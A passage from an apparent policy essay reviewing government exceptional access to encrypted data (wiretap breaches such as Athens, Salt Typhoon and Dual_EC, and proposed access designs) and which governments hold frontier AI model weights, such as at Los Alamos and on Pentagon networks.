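Even a correct account of the risks doesn't settle whether governments should require access, because the benefit to the police might be worth the loss. In 1998 Abelson and colleagues left that question to the market and to policymakers. In July 2015 they took a side and called the likely gains "at best minor and tactical". They also recalled an FBI unit's mistaken warning in 1992 that wiretaps could become useless within three years. The corresponding passage in the journal version omits the remark about minor gains. Rozenshtein argues that "secure enough" is always partly a value judgement, since it means deciding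 how much public safety to give up for safer data, and cryptographers have no special authority on that.

The 1998 edition of the 1997 paper put the burden of proof on the advocates of key recovery. In 2015, "Keys Under Doormats" listed some two dozen questions for governments, such as who would be liable if a fault exposed everyone's data and whether outsiders could review the design. It said that without a concrete proposal and adequate answers, legislators should "reject out of hand" any return to the policy of the 1990s. It compared exceptional access to a rule that ground controllers must be able to fly every aeroplane, which might help in a hijacking but which nobody takes seriously after working out what it would involve.

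A useful specification would have to cover more than the US government asked for in the 1990s. The cryptographers pointed out in 1998 that the government's export rules dealt with whether a product could recover keys when the police had authority, but included no method for the much harder task of keeping the keys from everyone else.

This demand is hard to reconcile with the authors' verdict, because they called the proposals unworkable while complaining that police requirements were too vague to analyse. Feigenbaum observed that to prove something can't be done securely at a reasonable cost, one has to know exactly what it is. The authors could answer that they had analysed what officials seemed to want, which was quick, secret access to almost everything. Their case against such access is strong, but they had only good questions about a narrower request and no proof that it would be unworkable.

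The US government's undefined request for "access" to AI models has the same defect. Nobody can estimate how much a government copy would increase the risk of theft until the government says whether it wants one.

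## What happened to the access systems that were built?

Key escrow never came into general use in the United States, so there is no record of how often a large escrow system fails. The nearest evidence comes from wiretapping features that governments have required in telephone networks. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), a 1994 US law, requires telephone companies to install equipment that can tap a customer's calls when a court orders it. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues wrote that state actors and others had exploited weaknesses related to such requirements in "a small but troubling number of cases". The known cases differ in what the intruders reached and in how well outsiders can verify what happened.

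### The tapped phones in Athens

The best-documented case is from Greece. In early 2003 Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, installed an update from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson on its switches, the computers that connect calls. The update included a component that copies a call to a second line so that the police can listen. Vodafone hadn't bought the companion program for managing and auditing taps, which staff would use to enter court orders and compare them with the taps actually running.

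*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the break-in using hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee. In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, someone installed hidden software on three telephone switches. The software had about 6,500 lines of code and altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 program modules in each switch. When one of about 100 targeted phones made or received a call, the software used Ericsson's wiretapping component to send a copy of the conversation to one of fourteen mobile phones the intruders had registered. It kept the list of tapped numbers in its own part of the memory and hid itself from the list of running programs. The intruders could turn off the switch's log by typing an ordinary command followed by six spaces.

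Intruders in Vodafone's Greek network tapped the phones of the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. The phones encrypted calls over the radio link, but the switches in Vodafone's core network handled them unencrypted.

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software, and the new version stopped some text messages from being delivered, which set off an automatic failure report. Ericsson's engineers investigated and told Vodafone about the hidden code on 4 March. Vodafone removed it four days later, which probably warned the intruders before the police could trace their phones. By these dates, the tapping lasted about seven months, although Abelson and colleagues put it at ten.

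Much of the evidence then disappeared. The switches kept their logs for only five days, a later upgrade wiped the records of who had logged in, and Vodafone destroyed the visitors' books on its normal schedule. Nobody has found any recordings, so it's unclear how many of the calls anyone listened to. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues still described the culprits as unknown.

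The intruders could rewrite a telephone switch while it was running, so they could perhaps have written their own code for copying calls, but Ericsson's component spared them the work. Blaze took the case as evidence that built-in wiretapping features attract abuse. Spinellis reports in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that Steven Bellovin, another of the cryptographers behind the 1997 and 2015 papers, agreed but also stressed logging and procedure, which Vodafone badly lacked. It is unclear whether a better-run company would have been safe. Even the audit program that Vodafone lacked might not have caught the taps, because the intruders kept the tapped numbers out of the official register that an audit would have checked.

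### Italy and Google

There is much less evidence about the Telecom Italia case. Abelson and colleagues wrote that "it appears" insiders at the company enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including politicians, judges and journalists. They thought the motive was money, possibly through blackmail, and concluded that no major political or business deal in Italy had been truly private. They cite an Italian newspaper article whose headline is about dossiers on a political party, but a telephone company's staff could compile dossiers from call records without listening to any calls. Abelson and colleagues also did not say whether the insiders used a feature that the law required. If their account is right, the wiretapping depended on corrupt staff, a danger the cryptographers had also raised about escrow agents.

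The public evidence about Google is a 2013 *Washington Post* report that relied on unnamed current and former officials. *CALEA Was a National Security Disaster Waiting to Happen* (Landau, 2024) quotes its main finding, that Chinese hackers who had broken into Google's servers several years earlier had reached a database with years of information about people under US surveillance. It isn't publicly known how much they copied. The database contained no decryption keys, and Google hadn't given the police a standing connection to its network. But any company that answers court orders has to keep some record of them, and a foreign intelligence service would want those records because they could show which of its agents the FBI is watching.

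### The switches that the NSA tested

Susan Landau, a cybersecurity researcher and co-author of *Keys Under Doormats*, asked the Federal Communications Commission in 2011 whether it tested the security of switches built to comply with CALEA. The commission enforced the law, but its engineers and lawyers told her they had never thought of testing the switches.

The NSA tested such switches because manufacturers needed its approval to sell them to the Defense Department. Later that year Richard George, who had retired from the agency by then, told Landau that it had found security problems in every switch it tested. The 2015 paper also cites these tests, but its source is the same private conversation. George didn't say how many switches were tested or describe the problems, and the manufacturers may have fixed them before any sale. The tests are still useful evidence because the NSA examined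 every switch that manufacturers submitted, not just those involved in a scandal. They show that flaws were common in that group, but not that anyone exploited them.

### Salt Typhoon

In autumn 2024 the US government disclosed that hackers working for China, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone and internet companies. The victims included at least nine major companies, among them Verizon and AT&T, and one target was Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement.

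A senior FBI official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that the hackers had reached the wiretap environment but had not necessarily used it as their way in. Many people concluded that they had. In May 2025 another FBI official, Brett Leatherman, confirmed that the hackers had got into CALEA systems "with some providers", according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025).

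Senator Maria Cantwell went further, saying that the hackers exploited the CALEA systems, which "became an open door for Chinese intelligence", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* (2025). She may be right about some companies, but the FBI's public statements don't establish it, and outsiders can't easily check. Cantwell asked the security firm Mandiant for its reviews of the affected networks, but she said AT&T and Verizon had apparently stopped the firm from cooperating, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026).

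Landau thought the breach "almost certainly" resulted from CALEA, though she acknowledged that no technical details had come out. She gave several reasons why the law might have made the hackers' work easier. Companies may send tapped calls to the police over the internet, where they once had to use leased lines. Automation has removed most of the employees a spy would once have had to corrupt. Wiretap orders are now stored in central databases. Some companies also connect to the police through intermediaries, so one break-in might expose several companies.

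These are good reasons to worry about the design, but the networks had other weaknesses. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a study that CISA commissioned and then withheld for four years. The study warned in June 2022 that American telephone networks had "major structural vulnerabilities" and that attackers could compromise them from anywhere in the world. One was an old signalling protocol called SS7. Former officials told Gallagher that the Salt Typhoon hackers used it for some early reconnaissance but not to break in.

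Hackers already inside a telephone network could probably have taken call records without any wiretap system, but CALEA clearly added a record of whom the government was watching. If the hackers copied the wiretap orders, as Landau feared, China could tell which of its agents the FBI had and had not found.

The government has also had trouble protecting such records itself. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on an internal network. The affected system contained surveillance results, such as the numbers a suspect had dialled, and personal details of people under investigation, according to the FBI's notice to Congress, obtained by the Associated Press (2026). Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the bureau had classed the breach as a major incident by April. The system was unclassified, so the breach is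 weak evidence of how well the FBI would protect a secret on a classified network.

### Dual_EC and the changed constant

A company that runs a wiretap feature knows it is there, but in the 2000s the NSA appears to have arranged a hidden way into encrypted data through the random numbers that computers use to make keys. A spy who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, however strong the encryption is.

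The method was a random number generator called Dual_EC, which NIST approved in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times. A computer can do this quickly, but when the numbers are large enough, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the multiplier from the result.

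The generator starts with a secret number, s, and repeats two steps:

1. It calculates sQ and outputs most of the digits of that point's first coordinate.
2. It calculates sP and uses that point's first coordinate as the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points picked a number d and then set P equal to dQ. A spy who knows d and sees one output is missing only 16 bits of the coordinate, so there are at most 65,536 possibilities to try. The correct one gives the point sQ, which the spy multiplies by d to get sP, because d × sQ = s × dQ. The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next secret number. From then on the spy can calculate everything the generator will produce, while the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know d.

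Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. Landau described what followed in *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2014). NIST kept its approval in place, and RSA Security kept Dual_EC as the default in a widely used toolkit. Then in September 2013, leaked documents described how the NSA had pushed a draft security standard through NIST. The documents didn't name Dual_EC, but Landau had little doubt that they meant it, and NIST soon advised people to stop using it. The NSA had never admitted to knowing d, but Landau considered the lack of any explanation for P and Q strong evidence that it knew. She described Dual_EC as a backdoor to which only the NSA had the key.

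Someone had already found a way around that exclusivity. The public only learned of it in December 2015, when Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, which companies use to encrypt traffic between offices. Checkoway and colleagues (2016) found in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that Juniper had adopted Dual_EC in 2008 with its own choice of Q, and that someone had replaced that Q in 2012. Whoever generated the new Q could have known the matching d.

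Juniper had said that a second generator would disguise Dual_EC's output, but a programming error prevented this. The firewalls therefore sent raw output over the internet whenever they set up a connection. To test the attack, Checkoway and colleagues put their own Q into a real Juniper device and decrypted a connection using only its recorded traffic. They studied the software, so their work can't show whose messages the intruder read. It is also unknown whether anyone had the secret d for Juniper's original Q.

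The intruder only had to change one constant, because the rest of the backdoor was already in the product. The attack didn't require stealing the NSA's secret or anyone else's, so even perfect protection of the original secret would not have prevented it.

### The seeds of the American curves

Unexplained numbers from the NSA have also caused suspicion that now looks mistaken. Many products use elliptic curves from an American standard adopted in 2000. The designers generated each curve by putting a long number, called a seed, through a public scrambling function. The NSA supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected the agency had tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

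An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from a joke phrase, so people searched for the phrase. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal AI models had found the real source in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reports reproducing the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

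This origin makes a backdoor much less plausible. The case against these curves was always weaker than the case against Dual_EC, where researchers could show exactly how the person who chose the constants could use them as a backdoor. Nobody had shown anything similar for the curves, and the suspicion depended mostly on the NSA's silence.

### How much the record proves

None of these cases is known to have involved the theft of escrowed keys. In Athens, the intruders took over a live wiretapping feature. At Google, and in part of the Salt Typhoon attacks, intruders reached records about surveillance. The intruder at Juniper changed a constant. These cases support the cryptographers' warning that an access feature gives intruders something new to attack, but they are only indirect evidence about how safely a government could store a secret. Thefts of hacking tools and files from government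 agencies are a closer comparison for that question.

The cases are also a biased sample, because a breach is more likely to be reported than a wiretap system that worked as intended for twenty years. Nobody has published a count of such systems, so these cases can't establish a failure rate. Ten systems with known breaches, for example, would be 10% of 100 systems but 0.1% of 10,000.

The public record is probably also missing some breaches. The Athens intruders might have stayed hidden much longer if their update hadn't disrupted text messages, and Juniper took about three years to find the changed constant. According to Landau, US intelligence agencies knew by 2016 of other intrusions like the one in Athens. This evidence doesn't show what share of systems failed.

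Even with a reliable failure rate, working out how much of the risk came from the access features would require a comparison with similar networks that lacked them. Salt Typhoon's hackers apparently broke into some networks by other routes. Athens is the clearest case of a wiretapping feature helping intruders, but Vodafone's poor controls made things worse.

These cases show that a government can't safely assume that no one else will use the access it asked for, or that whoever runs the system will notice an intruder quickly. The first assumption was false in Athens and, if the 2016 analysis is right, unsafe at Juniper too. A government that keeps model weights on a network can't safely count on quick detection either, although the cases don't show how likely a theft would be.

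## Can exceptional access be designed safely?

In 2015 the cryptographers challenged governments to produce a concrete design for access to encrypted data. Most of the designs that followed came from computer scientists outside government. Four of these scientists presented proposals at a cryptography conference in August 2018. Pfefferkorn (2018), in *CRYPTO 2018*, welcomed the event because experts could look for flaws, but feared that officials would cite the mere existence of the proposals as proof that safe access was possible. The US Attorney General did cite one of the new designs in a speech the following year.

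Most of these designs give up something the police had asked for in the 1990s, such as speed, secrecy or access from a distance.

### A key sealed inside the phone

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed a system called CLEAR for opening locked phones. The phone's maker creates a pair of keys. Anyone can lock data with the public key, but only the private key opens it. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies’ Framework*, describe how it would work:

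1. Ana's phone encrypts its storage with a key. It locks a copy of that key with the maker's public key and keeps the copy outside the encrypted storage.
2. Police who have the phone and a court order make it display the locked copy as a QR code.
3. They send the code to the maker, which opens it with the private key and returns the storage key. The maker would presumably keep its private key in tamper-resistant hardware.
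4. The phone unlocks and permanently blocks any change to its memory. This preserves the evidence but ruins the phone.

CLEAR avoids many of Clipper's problems. It doesn't help a spy who intercepts Ana's messages, and it needs no central store of keys because each user's key stays on their phone. A thief with the maker's private key would still have to get hold of each phone, and the owner would probably notice that it was missing or had stopped working.

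The cryptographer Eran Tromer found a flaw as soon as he saw the design presented. Suppose a gang has stolen Ana's phone. The gang makes it display its QR code, then alters another phone of the same model to show the same code. It then arranges for the police to seize the altered phone and try to get it opened. The maker receives a genuine police request and sends back Ana's storage key. When the police enter the key, the altered phone transmits it to the gang, which can now open Ana's phone. Ozzie had earlier shown the design to a small group that included security experts, and none of them had noticed the flaw.

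A better protocol, such as one that makes each phone prove its identity, might stop Tromer's attack, but other objections would remain. Bellovin and colleagues pointed out that anyone who obtained the maker's private key could open any of the maker's phones in their possession. Other countries would want the same access, and many would probably insist on unlocking centres within their borders, so the private key might have to exist in several places. Bellovin and colleagues also noted, in *Ray Ozzie’s crypto proposal* (Ars Technica, 2018), that a maker would have to recognise genuine requests from about 15,000 police agencies in the United States alone. A suspect could also defeat CLEAR with an app that adds another layer of encryption.

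Bellovin and colleagues called CLEAR "a sketch of an idea" and said it would be foolish to legislate on that basis. They accepted that someone might develop it into a safe system but didn't find this plausible.

### Possession and a delay

Stefan Savage, of the University of California, San Diego, published a more detailed design for locked phones in *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018). The phone stores a copy of its passcode in a component that it can write to but can't normally read. To retrieve the passcode, the police have to keep the phone for a long period. *Seldom* (2024), a paper on anonymous browsing, gives this period as hours to days. The police also need an authorisation from the maker that works only on that phone. According to Monteiro, the phone would show a notice at start-up if anyone had tried to unlock it this way.

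The delay would rarely matter to a detective who already has a suspect's phone in an evidence room, but it would prevent a border guard who takes Ana's phone for twenty minutes from searching it. If the delay were three days, an agency that wanted to search 10,000 phones would have to keep each one from its owner for three days, which it could hardly do in secret. But three days might be too long in urgent cases such as kidnappings.

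Savage's design has no master key, but the maker still has to guard whatever it uses to authorise access to each phone. Monteiro warns that such schemes could create vaults of billions of keys, which would attract criminals and tempt staff. Because access also requires having the phone, a thief could do less with stolen keys. Savage suggested remedies for Tromer's attack but didn't work them into a full protocol, and he presented the design as a starting point for research.

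### Do companies already guard keys as valuable as these?

Savage and Ozzie both argued that their designs would add little to the risk that people already accept with software updates. A phone installs an update only if the maker has signed it with a secret key, and someone who stole that key could sign a harmful version of the phone's software. After a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in 2015, the FBI asked a court to make Apple write and sign a version that would allow unlimited guesses at the passcode on an attacker's phone. The FBI dropped the case when an outside company unlocked the phone, but the case had shown that a signing key could help open a phone.

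Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied that a phone maker uses its signing key only to issue updates, perhaps once a month, but would need an unlocking key far more often. The FBI first said it had about 7,500 phones it couldn't open, then cut the figure to between one and two thousand, and local police would have many more. More staff would need access to a key used daily. A thief could also use a stolen unlocking key immediately on any phone in hand, while a signing key would only give the thief an opportunity to attack.

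Theft of a signing key may also be easier to detect than theft of a decryption key, which can be used on copied data without leaving a trace. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021) point out in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* that a thief who signs something leaves evidence, such as a fraudulent certificate or malware.

Savage answered that the maker could require several employees to approve each use and could keep records for auditors to check. Mayank Varia, another designer, suggested processing police requests only as often as the maker issues updates. Monteiro thinks the objection about frequent use is much weaker if police accept such a schedule.

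The comparison also assumes that companies guard their signing keys well, but in 2023 a Chinese hacking group was found to have one of Microsoft's. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign the digital passes that let customers into their accounts. The hackers used it to forge passes and read the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

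The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made it valid for businesses and governments too. Anyone holding the key could therefore open almost any account on Microsoft's e-mail service, anywhere in the world. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing consumer keys by hand and stopped that year after the process caused a major outage. It had no alarm to alert staff to the age of the keys in use.

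The theft came to light in June 2023, when the State Department, not Microsoft, noticed unusual access to its mailboxes in a log available only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key. In September it published a probable explanation, then found no evidence for it, but didn't correct the statement until the following March. The Board concluded that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

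After this theft, nobody can assume that a large, experienced company will keep such a key safe. Doing so may still be possible, because the Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud companies used protections that Microsoft lacked. The comparison with an update key is also inexact, since the stolen key signed account passes rather than software updates. The case does support Green and colleagues' point about detection, because the forged passes left entries in a log. If the hackers had stolen a decryption key and used it on data they had already copied, the State Department would have had nothing to notice.

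### A silent member of the chat

In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, called a government key that could open any user's data "catastrophically dumb" (Levy and Robinson, 2018). They suggested that a messaging company could instead add the police to a suspect's chat without telling anyone in it.

A company could add the police to an encrypted chat because it usually decides which devices belong to the chat. When Ana writes to Ben, her phone gets the keys of Ben's devices from the company's server and encrypts the message so that those devices can read it. Under a warrant, the company would add a police device to the list of devices in the chat. Ana's phone would then encrypt the message for the police as well, and the app would hide the notice that normally appears when someone joins.

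The plan has advantages over key escrow. Nobody has to store a key that opens old messages, so forward secrecy survives and the police can read only what Ana sends after they join. A member of the company's staff would have to carry out each request, which limits how many people the police can watch. Levy and Robinson compared the method to the old practice of clipping wires to a telephone line, and argued that users already rely on the company to connect them to the right people.

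That last argument is only partly right. In many apps, Ana and Ben can check for an impostor by comparing a code that their phones calculate from the keys in use. To keep the police hidden, the company would have to deceive users who make this check. Levy and Robinson wanted to suppress the notice only on the phones of the target and perhaps the target's contacts, but the company would have to either build that ability into everyone's app or send those people a special version. The plan avoids the risk of a stolen master key, but anyone who took over the company's system for adding police devices could listen to chats unseen, much as the intruders in Athens used Vodafone's wiretapping feature.

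Forty-seven civil society groups, security researchers and technology companies signed an *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019) in response to the proposal, according to *Open Letter to GCHQ on the Threats Posed by the Ghost Proposal* (Franklin and Thompson, 2019).

Levy and Robinson had presented the idea as a starting point for discussion, along with six principles. Three of these are that governments can't expect access every time, that access shouldn't change how much users have to trust a company, and that transparency is essential. The silent participant fits the first well, but it fits the second only if users never check who is in their chat.

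### Making access costly or public

Other designers tried to make abuse expensive. Charles Wright and Varia proposed weakening each message key just enough for someone to break it with a great deal of computing. Monteiro gives their estimates as hundreds of millions to billions of dollars up front, then $1,000 to $1 million per message. After the upfront cost, reading all 21,900 messages that Ana sent Ben over three years would cost about $22 million to $22 billion more. There is no key to steal, but a hostile state could pay as easily as the FBI, and nothing in the design requires a warrant or reveals that someone has broken a message.

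*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposes that police should have to find a group of strangers before they can open a phone. Each phone secretly picks a set of strangers' phones at random. To learn who the strangers are, the police need approval from a group of institutions such as courts and universities. Officers must then find enough of the strangers in person and use their phones to approve the request. Many members of the public would therefore learn about a programme that opened thousands of phones. The design could still fail if a government coerced all the institutions and silenced the strangers.

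Green and colleagues wanted to make secret access mathematically impossible. In their system, the police can't read anything until they have posted notice of an active warrant on a public ledger that nobody can alter. The notice needn't name the suspect. It could list only the court and the type of crime, for example, with the warrant attached in encrypted form.

Ana's phone fetches the latest notice and produces two encrypted copies of her message, one for Ben and one for the police. Let *m* be the message, written as a number, and let *θ* be 1 if the warrant covers that message and 0 if it doesn't. The police can calculate only *m* × *θ* from their copy. If the warrant covers Ben's messages from 1 March onward, the police get the text of a message Ana sends him on 2 March. They get zero from a message she sent him on 28 February or one she sends to someone else. Ana's phone never detects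 whether the result was zero.

The ledger contains no secrets, so a thief gains nothing by breaking into it. A corrupt judge and a corrupt police officer could still approve an improper warrant together, but they couldn't hide that they had activated it.

This works for messages sent after the warrant. Police often want earlier ones, which Green and colleagues found much harder to handle. When Ana sends a message, nobody knows whether a warrant will ever cover it, so her phone would have to encrypt it in a way that a future proof of publication could open. That requires a tool called extractable witness encryption, in which a proof takes the place of a key. Cryptographers have versions of a weaker tool, witness encryption, for some special kinds of proof, but they think a general extractable version is unlikely to exist. Green and colleagues proved that any system with their safeguards that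 also opened old messages would amount to a form of extractable witness encryption. They concluded that access to past messages may be inherently open to abuse.

The proof doesn't rule out a special-purpose solution, but it makes the cryptographers' argument about forward secrecy more precise. Even access to future messages requires phones to stay in regular contact with the system, and criminals could encrypt their messages separately before sending them. Green and colleagues said they weren't proposing the system for real use.

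### Phones in custody and messages in transit

The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) sought common ground by listing eight questions to ask of any policy, rather than judging individual designs. The questions cover a policy's usefulness to investigators, its effects on security, civil liberties and trade, its cost, its fit with existing law, its consequences abroad and its oversight.

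The report said that adding exceptional access always weakens security "to some degree" and that leaving it out always hampers investigations somewhat. How much security is lost depends on the details of the design and how people operate it. This position accepts the cryptographers' basic point but allows that some loss of security may be acceptable.

A year later, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the report of the working group that saw more promise in access to seized phones than to messages in transit. Some members had worked in law enforcement and intelligence, so the group's conclusions are hard to attribute to professional hostility to government access.

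Phones differ from messages partly because the police have to seize them physically. They can't seize a million phones without people noticing, but one remote system could copy a million conversations. Monteiro objects that such comparisons treat privacy only as a matter of security. Even a perfectly secure scheme would put a means of surveillance in the phones of people nobody suspects, and the National Academies' questions give no clear reason to reject such a scheme.

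### Laws and orders since 2018

In December 2018, without waiting for a safe design, Australia passed the Assistance and Access Act, which is still its main law on exceptional access. The Act lets agencies order companies to help them and, in some cases, to build new capabilities, but it doesn't prescribe a technical design. An order cannot require a "systemic weakness", so the Act doesn't simply compel companies to build a master key. The limits of an order depend largely on what counts as systemic.

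According to *Written testimony of Chloe Squires*, Britain's Home Office adopted Levy and Robinson's principles as the basis for its dealings with companies. In early 2025, however, it gave Apple a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 concerning an optional feature that gives customers' cloud storage end-to-end encryption. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain and challenged the order. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the challenge secret, but the tribunal refused. The government's request is hard to reconcile with the principle that transparency is essential.

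News reports then said that Britain had agreed to drop the order after President Trump and other senior US officials intervened. Later reports described a second order limited to British citizens' data. According to Monteiro, Apple had still not restored the feature in early 2026. British customers had lost a protection and gained none of the safeguards that Savage or Green had devised. Their cloud data went back to ordinary storage, where Apple holds the keys and can hand over data under a warrant.

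The European Commission published a roadmap on police access to data in June 2025 and promised a further plan in 2026 to identify technologies that could give the police access to encrypted data while protecting security and fundamental rights. The roadmap isn't a law and doesn't specify a method. A separate EU proposal would have made companies scan private messages for child abuse images, but by early 2026 negotiators had removed the requirement to scan messages on users' devices.

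European countries also face a legal limit. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found it disproportionate to require a messaging company to be able to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages, because this would weaken security for every user. One legal commentator thinks the judgment leaves room for a method that avoids this, so a convincing design could matter in court as well as in politics.

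Canada's government introduced Bill C-2 in June 2025. It would have let ministers order communications companies to build and maintain means of access, with an exception similar to Australia's for systemic vulnerabilities. That October, the government moved other parts of the bill into a new one, C-12, and left the disputed access powers in C-2.

These measures either let governments demand access or set out plans for it, but none contains the kind of specification the cryptographers asked for in 2015.

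### What the risk depends on

The designs differ most in what someone could do after stealing their secrets or taking over their controls:

| Design | Does the user need to have the phone? | Who could notice? | What could an intruder read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key escrow with one agent's key | No | Probably nobody | All recorded messages, old and new |
| CLEAR | Yes | The owner, whose phone stops working | Any phone the intruder has |
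| Savage's design | Yes, for hours or days | The owner, who sees a notice | Any phone the intruder can keep that long |
| Silent participant | No | Few people, if the app hides it well | New messages in the chats the intruder joins |
| Publicly logged access to future messages | No | Anyone who reads the ledger | New messages covered by a published warrant |

None of the newer designs is ready for general use, but an intruder would gain much less from some than from others. The gain is smaller when access covers one person at a time, can be seen as it happens, does not have to be immediate, and requires the police to have the device in front of them. Forms of government access are therefore not all equally dangerous, and a safe method for seized phones would not make it safe to tap messages.

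The same conditions are useful for judging a government's access to an AI model, except that physical possession does not limit that access. An officer who holds Ana's phone can reach only what is on it, but an agency that holds a readable file of weights has the whole model.

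## Which governments hold or can reach frontier model weights today?

The clearest public case of a government site storing a closed frontier model's weights is Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. (A frontier model is among the most capable of its time, and a closed model is one whose developer doesn't publish the weights.) In most other known cases, either a company seems to keep the weights or too little is public to tell.

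| Case | Most likely arrangement | Does the government have the file? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | Sealed deployment or working copy | The file is on site, but it isn't public who controls it |
| OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks | Hosted access | Probably not, by OpenAI's description |
| Anthropic's Claude on classified networks | Sealed deployment, or hosting by another company | Unknown |
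| Testing before release | Hosted access or a temporary copy | Unknown |
| The NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Hosted access | Apparently not |
| Open models such as Kimi K3 | Working copy | Any government can download it |

Anyone can download the weights of open models, so a government with a copy doesn't need to keep it secret. No government has disclosed a sealed deposit of a frontier model's weights.

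### The briefcases at Los Alamos

In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (January 2025), OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists at two other nuclear laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share Venado.

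The weights of OpenAI's o3 model arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May 2025. Joshua Keating, a journalist who visited the laboratory in January 2026, reports in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. Announcements by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) and NNSA (2025), the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons programme, confirm that the laboratory's Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network by August. Neither announcement describes the delivery, so that account depends on Keating's report.

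The accounts differ on when Venado joined that network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025), published in mid-May, describes the move as under way. Keating dates it to August and says that scientists used the model for a wide range of research before then. If he is right, the weights spent about three months on a machine that wasn't yet classified.

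One user got Kimi K3 to work on sixteen processors, and Venado has 2,560 of the same generation, so the laboratory probably has enough computing power to run o3, though OpenAI hasn't published that model's size. Scientists type questions at their desks, much as they would with ChatGPT, so ordinary users don't need access to the weights. Demand was overwhelming from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," Gary Grider, who directs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Keating.

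It is much less clear who controls the file. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it would review how the laboratories used the model and that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. That gives the company a say over which projects go ahead, but it doesn't show whether the laboratory's system administrators can read the weights, copy them to another machine or train them further. No one has said publicly whether the weights are encrypted on Venado or whether OpenAI can demand them back.

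Venado isn't connected to the wider internet, so OpenAI can't switch the model off remotely. It would need someone on site or the laboratory's cooperation. The armed escort suggests that OpenAI wanted to keep the weights secret, but it protected them only in transit. Los Alamos therefore physically holds a 2025 frontier model, which could be either a sealed deployment or a working copy.

A private contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the NNSA, so it is unclear whether the government itself has custody of the weights. The custodian could be Triad, the NNSA, OpenAI or some combination, and each would have different staff and different reasons to be careful.

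### The Pentagon's classified networks

In 2026 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement covers two grades of classified network and "lawful operational use", but doesn't mention weights. Several of the companies mainly sell computing power or chips, so one company may supply a model while another runs the machines that store it.

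OpenAI had described its own terms in February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI operates the safety software around them, including classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the department's staff. OpenAI also said it would not supply models without safety training or install models on devices in the field, and that it could end the contract if the department broke the terms. This is hosted access in most respects, although OpenAI didn't say whose cloud it was or whether the servers were on government land.

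Anthropic has described nearly the opposite arrangement for its model, Claude. In April 2026 it told a federal appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude after deployment on classified military networks, Newsday reported. It also said it could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If so, the Pentagon doesn't depend on Anthropic's continuing permission the way a customer with ordinary hosted access does. But the filing doesn't show that the Pentagon can read the weights, because a cloud company could be running the servers for it.

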